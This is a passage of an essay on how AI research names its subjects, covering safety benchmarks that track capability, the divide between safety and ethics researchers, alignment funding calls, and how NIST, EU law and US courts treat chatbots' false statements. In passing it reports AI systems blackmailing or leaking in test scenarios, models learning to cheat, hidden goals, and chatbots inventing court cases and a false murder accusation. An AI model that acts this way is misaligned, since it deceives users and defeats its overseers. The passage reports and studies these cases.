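where c is the model's stated confidence and a is the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the other. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated when it is not.

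The researchers mention the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. This is one of the clearer ways a word could mislead a field, since a laboratory that reports a higher score on an "alignment" benchmark may only have built a more capable model. Their evidence that laboratories could present capability gains as alignment or safety progress is stronger than their evidence of how often laboratories do so. In the one example they give, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety measure, although the benchmark's builders had included that part only as an ordinary question-answering comparison.

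They conclude from these results that theoretical arguments about alignment are a counterproductive guide to research, which goes too far. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly reward capable assistants, so their scores are little evidence of what a model would do for a fraudster. Because these tests don't measure alignment separately from capability, the results don't show that the two are the same.

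### Objections to the method

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an online forum post by four of the researchers, summarised the study and advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve anyway. One reader objected that the correlations describe the recent history of AI rather than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the WMDP correlation could change sign without any change to the test. The reader added that a researcher could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

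Adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the models and do not show a causal connection, but defended them as a starting point for working out which problems will persist. That is reasonable for choosing research projects, but a high correlation does not show that a benchmark is irrelevant to safety. Brakes matter to a car's safety even if they improve along with its engine as manufacturers gain experience.

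The word "safetywashing", which is modelled on "greenwashing", has also drawn an objection. A reader of the forum post *Beware safety washing* pointed out that anyone can check a greenwashing company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader also thought that making a model unbiased and not hateful was relevant to safety, whereas the post had treated such work as a distraction. A benchmark's correlation with capability cannot settle that dispute, because it measures whether the benchmark is distinct from capability, not whether it deserves the name "safety".

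### Newer tests of the same question

Two studies from 2026 again compared safety benchmarks with capability tests and also found that scores on some safety benchmarks correlate with capability. A third study compared safety benchmarks only with one another. Together, the three studies suggest that the benchmarks do not all measure a single quantity called safety.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks for the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, more capable models did worse. Refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) were the exceptions. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and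 a test of over-refusal showed little sign of measuring capability.

The study also explains how a bias test can reward reasoning. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, so it may account for some of the overlap between concepts. They also warn that safety concepts may have several dimensions, in which case tests could agree weakly without being bad tests.

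*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found several factors in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77%. One factor was strictness in refusing requests and another concerned harm that depends on context; the two were correlated (0.65) but distinct. An average of all eight scores could therefore hide that a model is strong on one factor and weak on another.

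*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. With 52.7% of records unsafe, it scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

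The link with capability also depended on the measure. A composite of two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers added newer models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared among 18 models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations may be similarly unstable, though the strongest ones are less likely to be due to chance.

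AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Among the 18 models with results on three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. The AgentHarm score alone does not show whether the model was unwilling to do the tasks or unable to.

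## Who publishes together and what funders pay for

Some researchers test models for prejudice and call their subject AI ethics, while others test for deception or knowledge of weapons and call theirs AI safety. Both groups want to prevent harm from AI, but they seem to write few papers together, perhaps partly because of the separate names. Funders use the same names in their calls for proposals, so comparing those calls with the grants they award is one way to check whether a word changes what researchers do.

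### How Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure the divide. It started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems.

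1. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, mostly from surveys of each field, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched. A score of 1 made it a "pure" safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one.
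4. They combined the scores of each author's papers in the same way.
5. They linked people who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. The resulting network had 4,564 authors.

A paper that matches "jailbreaking", "red teaming", "guardrails" and "hate speech" would score 0.75, because only the last is an ethics keyword. The sorting produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones (9.5%).

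The language model was needed because the keywords were poor at recognising relevant papers. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught 91% of safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. The ethics keywords caught 80% of ethics papers and had a false-positive rate of 56%.

### How separate the two camps are

In the network of authors, 83.1% of links joined two people in the same camp. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been about 50%, since the camps were similar in size. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of same-camp links rose to 90.7%.

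In their other well-known result, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of them. The abstract states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the detailed results give this figure for authors. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people on whom the whole network depends, and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

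The distances between authors also show a less clear split than the headline figure. A chain of at most five links joined 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. With randomly assigned labels, 21.5% of the cross-camp pairs would have been joined, so the camps are somewhat separate. Yet by this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers. With chains of up to seven links, the separation between the camps was no longer statistically significant.

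The labelling method also creates some of the separation. Each co-author of a paper is labelled with its keywords. An author counts as pure safety only if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword, so a pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author. The links between the camps must therefore involve people with a mixed record, who were presumably counted on one side or the other. These people made up 51% of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two communities that don't work together.

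Roytburg and Miller tested the 83.1% against networks with shuffled labels and found it was far too high to be chance. But shuffling also breaks the connection between two co-authors' labels and the paper they share, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if nobody preferred their own camp. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only papers they wrote without each other.

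### A divide partly made of words

The study's main limitation is that the researchers sorted papers by their words and then found that people who use different words seldom write together. This matters most when judging the effect of vocabulary. If two teams study chatbots' false statements, and one writes about "truthfulness" and the other about "misinformation", the first paper counts as safety and the second as ethics. "Scalable oversight" is a safety keyword and "human-in-the-loop" an ethics keyword, although both concern people checking what a system does. "Explainability" counts as safety, whether the explanation is for an engineer or a rejected loan applicant.

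The researchers asked the language model to name each paper's field as well as judge its relevance. They used the keyword counts instead of these field labels, which would have depended less on single words. Comparing the two sets of labels would be an easy way to estimate how much of the divide comes from word choice.

Five years earlier, a team in Zagreb had drawn the boundary in a different place. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications from 1985 to 2019 and treated ethics and policy as branches of safety, alongside technical work. They adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results in Scopus were relevant. Their search for "AI ethics" included "friendly AI", "superintelligence" with "risk", and "existential risk" with "AI". Several subjects have since changed sides:

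| Subject | Juric and colleagues, 2020 | Roytburg and Miller, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Ethics, within safety | Safety |
| Fairness and bias | Technical safety | Ethics |
| Privacy | Technical safety | Ethics |
| AI governance | Policy, within safety | Ethics |
| Interpretability | Technical safety | Safety |

Under the 2020 scheme, almost all of the 6,442 conference papers would count as safety research, leaving no divide to measure. Juric and colleagues found that work on ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and faster since 2010, while there was almost no work on policy before 2018. Part of the growth in "ethics" would therefore have been work on superintelligence, which few people at an AI ethics conference would now consider part of their field.

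The divide goes beyond labels. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) described three groups with different histories and fears. AI safety researchers worried about extinction, researchers on fair machine learning about inequality, and a third group, from robotics and control engineering, about accidents. Fairness researchers already had their own conference, while safety researchers met at workshops attached to larger events. People who attend different meetings have fewer chances to become co-authors. About a fifth of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection (1,349) came from two conferences on ethics and fairness.

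### Whether safety research takes resources from present harms

Roytburg and Miller think a disagreement about priorities lies behind the separation. Critics of AI safety make what the paper calls the distraction argument:

1. Talent, money and public attention are limited.
2. Much safety research spends them on catastrophes that are unlikely or speculative.
3. AI is already harming people, especially members of marginalised groups.
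4. Safety research therefore delays help for the people whom AI harms now.

Safety researchers can dispute the second step, because even a small chance of extinction might justify a large effort. They can also point out that the conclusion assumes the same resources would otherwise have gone to present harms.

It is often doubtful that private donations to AI safety would otherwise have gone to research on fairness. Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on beneficial AI in 2015 after seeing leading researchers sign an open letter on the subject. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, later gave $5 million to a US government programme on safe AI and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Neither donor was obviously choosing between this work and research on discrimination in hiring. A science agency with a fixed budget,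 however, has less for other programmes when it spends money on one, though the programme that loses out might be research on faster chips rather than fairness. Researchers' time is also limited, so a student writing a thesis on deceptive models has less time to study biased ones.

Public attention may be less of a fixed quantity than the argument assumes. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported survey experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who have a limited number of hearings and may have to choose between the two.

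Some engineers object in turn that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too general to guide changes to a model. Without taking sides, Roytburg and Miller argue that each field needs the other's methods.

### "Robust and beneficial" in 2015

Musk's money went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Its call for proposals mostly avoided the vocabulary of either camp. According to Communications of the ACM, the institute planned to award $6 million for research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" instead of more capable. It gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became much more capable. Applicants could come from law, economics, ethics or education as well as computer science.

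The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, although a later page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the sum at $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, as its own review of the programme records (Open Philanthropy (2017) published it two years later). The word "safety" appeared in the headline of the announcement, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, but the winners' subjects were as varied as the call:

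- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned to build simple models of the problems that very powerful systems might pose, and called this "the AI alignment problem", less than a year after MIRI had adopted the term.
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions to people.
- Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm.
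- Heather Roff studied how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control".
- Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI.
- Nick Bostrom of Oxford received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a centre on AI policy and strategy.

Roytburg and Miller's keywords would now put "meaningful human control" under ethics and Bostrom's interest in existential risk under safety. One programme funded both, which shows that a funder can support work in both fields if its call for proposals does not separate them.

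### "Safe" systems at the National Science Foundation

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million over two years for research on "learning-enabled systems", its term for systems that include machine learning. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is unusually precise about safety. Applicants had to state a safety property in plain English, list the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. The unwanted behaviour they could study included unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The second phrase fairly describes misalignment, although the call doesn't rely on that word.

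The call also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, as well as proposals that would improve safety mainly "as a downstream effect" of better performance on ordinary measures. A careful reviewer could have used the second exclusion to reject much of what critics call safetywashing.

The NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most of them are about machines that move or control something:

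- Princeton University is developing a monitor that watches self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary.
- Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, are testing learning systems that help to run power grids.
- The University of Virginia is generating rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software might fail.
- Harvard University is looking for mathematical assurances that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, will not stray from its intended behaviour.
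- The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the University of Illinois are checking and enforcing limits on what a model generates.

Only the last two are clearly about generative models. In this programme, "safe" mostly meant avoiding accidents, as it does for the robotics and control engineers whom Andrus and colleagues described. Open Philanthropy had joined because it was interested in much more powerful systems. The shared word let the two funders pay for one programme with different dangers in mind, but the detailed rules and the applicants' expertise determined what research they funded.

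### "Superalignment" at OpenAI

OpenAI used a much narrower word, "superalignment", for the $10 million in grants it announced with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in December 2023. The grants were for research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems. Laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships.

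The call included interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them judge work too difficult to check unaided. It also included "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI published its own paper on that idea the same day, so hardly any applicant can have had a record of research under that name. But machine-learning researchers had long studied how to learn from unreliable labels, and some could have applied with much the same methods. OpenAI had coined "superalignment" for an internal team only five months before the call, and dissolved the team in May 2024.

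### "Alignment" in a British fund

The largest of the four programmes is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's call, *The Alignment Project*, defines alignment as making AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". It does not specify whom "our" refers to, a question on which Christiano's and Russell's definitions differ. Its two priority questions are more specific: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

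More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied for grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced grants for 60 in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute promised another round that summer, but according to *The Alignment Project*, the scheme is now closed and a similar one is unlikely in 2026.

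The funded projects differ widely:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden goals.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, for instance, what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
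- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns.
- Linglong Kong, a fellow of the Canadian institute Amii, is testing whether further training during use can correct models that have learned to cheat. Bei Jiang, also at Amii, is estimating the frequency of very rare failures with statistical methods from other fields. Each receives $165,000 for the first year, Amii (2026) reports.

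An earlier scheme at the same institute, for AI safety, allows a rough comparison. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* describes AI safety as protecting society from "present and future harms". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the scheme's 20 awards, of up to £200,000 each, were for safeguarding the infrastructure and social systems into which companies and governments are putting AI. The institute thus used "safety" for a call about hospitals, markets and transport, and "alignment" for a call about systems that might act against people's intentions. This difference in content makes the labels informative to applicants, but it doesn't show that the institute chose the content because of the word.

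Britain also funds alignment research under other names. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that another public agency, ARIA, had already committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Counting only grants with "alignment" in their titles would miss that larger sum.

### New work or old work with a new label

A researcher who wins an alignment grant has not necessarily begun to do something new. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the Stanford optimiser, and could have studied it just to speed up training. The grant pays for tests at a larger scale and for research into whether the method can steer a model towards aligned behaviour. Bergemann and Morris were known for their theory of information long before they applied it to AI. Jiang is deliberately importing existing methods. All three projects apply old tools to a new question,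 so more than the label has changed, but they do not amount to a new field.

In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute sorts problems by academic discipline and invites people who see a connection with their own research to apply. Its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) makes work on data privacy or on software and hardware security eligible "if linked to AI safety and security risks". An applicant could meet that condition by redesigning an experiment or by rewriting an introduction. Reviewers have to work out which the applicant did, and applicants have a financial reason to make that hard to tell.

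Older programmes may also have funded work that would have happened without them. Alex Aiken's project under the 2015 programme aimed to prove mathematically that programs for reasoning about probability are correct. That is useful for safety, but researchers were already verifying software for many other reasons. Fallenstein's project is more likely to have needed this funder, because few others would have paid for research on superintelligent systems in 2015.

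What the 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund did next could help show whether the fund changed what people studied. If most of them carried out their projects anyway under other headings, the fund mainly relabelled research that would have happened without it. If they returned to unrelated subjects while the winners worked on alignment, the fund did change what people studied, though that would be evidence for the effect of £27 million rather than of the word "alignment".

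### The keyword search of US science grants

The strongest candidate for a direct effect of wording on funding is a review of active grants rather than a call for proposals. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their support for diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. In early February *The Washington Post* reported that NSF staff were searching thousands of active grants for a list of terms that included "women", "trauma", "institutional" and "bias". Staff then examined the matching grants to decide whether they conflicted with the president's orders.

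Around the same time, Senator Ted Cruz published a separate list of more than 3,400 NSF grants, worth over $2 billion, that his committee's staff had accused of promoting such ideas. ProPublica found that the list included a study of the evolution of mint plants, whose description used the words "diversify" and "female".

In April the NSF began to cancel grants that it considered out of line with its priorities, and within about six weeks it had ended well over a thousand. It named misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion in particular. As the mint study shows, a word could put a grant on a politician's keyword list by accident. A grant's presence on the list does not mean that it was cancelled, and grants that were not on it could be cancelled too.

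The order of events also limits what the words can explain, because the president had decided to end a kind of spending before officials used the words to find it. A project that really was about diversity was already a target, and the word only helped officials find it. The word had its own effect only when it exposed an unrelated project to review or cancellation, or when a project of the targeted kind escaped because its authors had described it differently.

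AI research is especially likely to produce accidental matches in keyword searches. "Bias" can mean prejudice, but in statistics it is the average error of an estimate, and in a neural network it is a number that each unit adds to its input. A search for the word would match all three. Even the NSF's programme on safe systems would have been matched, because its summary of the UCLA project includes a promise to "prevent bias and discrimination" as well as to align AI systems with human values. Such a match would show only that the project was at risk of review.

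It is unclear how many AI projects the NSF cancelled, and even less clear how many it would have kept if the applicants had chosen other words. Finding out would require comparing each cancelled AI grant with a surviving grant for similar research whose summary contained none of the listed terms. A search for such terms would also affect one of the two camps that Roytburg and Miller describe more than the other. Their ethics keywords include "gender bias", "racism" and "disinformation", while their safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "red teaming". Two researchers auditing the same model could therefore face different risks, depending on whether they called their work a fairness audit or a safety evaluation.

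## How standards, data protection law and courts name AI's false statements

Standards bodies, legislators and judges use different terms for AI's false statements. The US standards agency prefers "confabulation", while European data protection law treats them as a matter of whether information is accurate. In two of the best-known American cases, the judges referred to fake citations and mistaken output.

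### NIST's choice of "confabulation"

In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. President Biden had ordered the guide the year before. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a "profile" that supplements NIST's general framework of the same name, from January 2023. The guide lists twelve risks, including help with making weapons, leaks of personal data and damage to the environment. The second is confabulation, "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The guide's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

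A later passage widens NIST's definition of "confabulation" to include output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system generated earlier. The term therefore covers unfaithfulness to the input and self-contradiction as well as factual errors, and is no narrower than "hallucination". A summary that adds the mayor's correct age is a confabulation under the longer definition but not under the shorter one.

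NIST mentions "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names. According to a footnote, some commenters objected that both words anthropomorphise AI, which NIST considers itself a risk. The footnote includes no such objection to "confabulation", although that word also describes something patients do.

The draft that NIST had released for comment in April 2024 already used the word, but explained it differently.

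| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Who objects to the other two names in the footnote | NIST itself | "Some commenters" |
| Reason for objecting | They can anthropomorphise AI; the main text adds that they imply consciousness and deliberate deceit | They anthropomorphise AI |
| Cause of the false output | "Not an inherent flaw" of language models, but a result of training them to predict the next word | "A natural result" of how generative models are designed |
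| Effect on users in the short definition | None mentioned | They may be misled or deceived |

NIST chose its term before the public consultation, so the responses cannot have prompted the choice, though members of its working group may have made the same point earlier. NIST kept the term but moved its explanation of the cause closer to that of critics who say that a chatbot making things up is working as designed.

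The responses to the draft dealt more with how NIST organised the risks. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 information and software companies, wanted NIST to sort them under the qualities of trustworthy AI in its existing framework. SIIA put confabulation under "valid and reliable" and "explainable and interpretable". The final version lists such qualities for every risk, and for confabulation it includes SIIA's two plus safety and fairness. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, advised NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of general AI risks, since many of the same precautions would work for both.

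### Whether another word would have changed the advice

The final version suggests 212 actions and tags each with the risks it addresses. Eighteen are tagged with confabulation, including setting minimum standards of performance before release, checking the sources and citations in a system's output, testing systems in realistic conditions, and keeping records of errors and near misses. Only four of the 18 are tagged with confabulation alone. The others also address risks such as weak information security, which is consistent with EPIC's argument.

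NIST would probably have listed the same 18 actions if it had used "hallucination" instead of "confabulation". None of them relies on the comparison with patients who fill gaps in their memory. If NIST had taken that comparison seriously, it might have suggested that systems should recognise and admit gaps in what they know. None of the actions involves a system declining to answer, although abstention is central to the argument about how benchmarks reward guessing.

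How NIST divided the risks mattered more than what it called them. It suggests two obvious precautions against false statements, comparing a system's output with known facts and using fact-checking techniques, but tags both "information integrity", a separate risk that covers misinformation and disinformation. NIST also planned to let organisations search its suggested actions by risk. A hospital that searched for "confabulation" would find advice to check citations but not to check facts.

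The separation could matter again because in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the parent framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST is now revising. If NIST edited the 2024 guide in the same way, the fact-checking advice would be more likely to be cut than the advice on confabulation, although both are meant to catch false statements.

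NIST's staff have not kept to the term the agency chose in 2024. In March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on what can go wrong once an AI system is in use. The report lists "hallucination" among the problems, without defining it, and lists "false claims" separately. It also identifies the field's lack of common terminology as a problem. One passing mention of "hallucination" suggests that the 2024 choice had little influence even inside NIST, though it does not amount to a change of policy.

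### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation". Its closest provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Providers must also make the systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

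The article does not set a minimum score. The appropriate level depends on a system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act leaves how to measure it largely to benchmarks and technical standards. For a program that sorts loan applications, accuracy could be the share it sorts correctly. For a system that writes long answers, someone would first have to decide whether an unsupported but true sentence counts as an error, which is the old question of whether to judge faithfulness or factuality.

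Article 15 also applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A general chatbot that names the wrong architect for a bridge is not in that class. The class includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not those that help lawyers write briefs. An invented precedent could therefore raise a question under Article 15 if it came from a judge's research tool, but normally not if it came from a lawyer's. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models mainly to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties do not include a general duty to make the models' answers accurate.

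### Accuracy in data protection law and the noyb complaints

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further when a false statement is about a person, requiring personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data, and people can demand that errors about them be corrected. The rule applies whether or not a chatbot sounded confident or had a source text. It also separates false personal data from real personal data that a chatbot reveals, which a strict definition of hallucination groups together. A real telephone number, for example, is accurate data, so revealing it is a privacy problem.

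The Austrian privacy group noyb has twice invoked the rule against ChatGPT. In 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that the "hallucinating" tool had invented wrong answers that OpenAI could not correct (Dawn, 2025).

The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, was about a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, ChatGPT answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and of trying to murder the third. It said the two boys had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. None of this had happened, but Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* points out that the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his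 children. Holmen was most afraid that someone would read the story and believe it.

OpenAI replied that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. The newer version can search the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer. Noyb still objects because it believes the false information remains in the system. It also rejects the defence that ChatGPT warns users about mistakes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* quotes noyb's lawyer as saying that a "tiny disclaimer" after false information "clearly isn't enough". The maximum fine for a breach is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

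It is hard to say what OpenAI would have to correct. The regulation suits records that a clerk can find and change, such as a wrong date of birth in a customer database. But heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains that a chatbot can make a false statement about someone without it being stored anywhere, and that developers can only block certain answers or topics. If the law applies to what the model stores, there may be nothing to correct. If it applies to the model's answers, any false answer about a living person could be a breach, and a filter might be a reasonable step towards fixing it.

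Neither authority appears to have published a decision on the complaints, so that question is still open. It will depend on what "personal data" and "reasonable" mean, not on whether regulators call the AI's answer a hallucination. Noyb used the word in a complaint meant to hold an AI maker responsible, which counts against the idea that the word excuses makers.

### Invented citations in court

*Mata v. Avianca* made lawyers aware that chatbots can invent court decisions. The case was an injury claim against an airline, and OpenAI was not a party. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that they had submitted "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes and citations". He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI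 tool, but said lawyers must check what they file. These lawyers had stood by the cases even after the court questioned whether they existed.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about false AI-generated material. The database is called *AI Hallucination Cases*, but it lists its best-known entry, *Mata*, under "fabricated" case law.

The number of cases has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The legal software company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is three times as many in less than ten months, or about five new entries a day. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society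 found that its sample of American cases from the database was out of date almost as soon as the analysis was written. The figures include only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a court addressed it, so part of the growth could come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

Specialised software has not removed the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, as a recent example.

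UNC Law Library also describes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The filer is responsible for an error whether a chatbot invented the case or a lawyer misremembered it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The maker of the software is usually not a party in citation cases, but OpenAI was the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit over a chatbot's defamatory output. Fred Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with that lawsuit,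 sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023.

The court first refused to dismiss the claim, without giving reasons, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. After the two sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, which the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*:

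1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", had seen repeated warnings, and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
2. **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility, and he had not done that either.
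3. **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise, she reasoned, a developer would be liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that would be strict liability rather than negligence. In the passages that Goldman quotes, Cason mostly writes of "errors" and "mistaken output". "Hallucination" appears there in the testimony of OpenAI's expert witness, who said the company had gone to great lengths to reduce it, which Walters did not challenge.

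### Whether the word protected the makers

Critics of "hallucination" argue that the word excuses the companies that build chatbots. The rulings on invented citations seem to do little to support this argument, even though lawyers pay the fines and developers do not. The courts were deciding whether the lawyers had done their own duty, and would have reached the same answer if a trainee had invented the precedents. In *Mata*, the judge used the blunt words "fake" and "non-existent", and the chatbot's maker still bore none of the responsibility.

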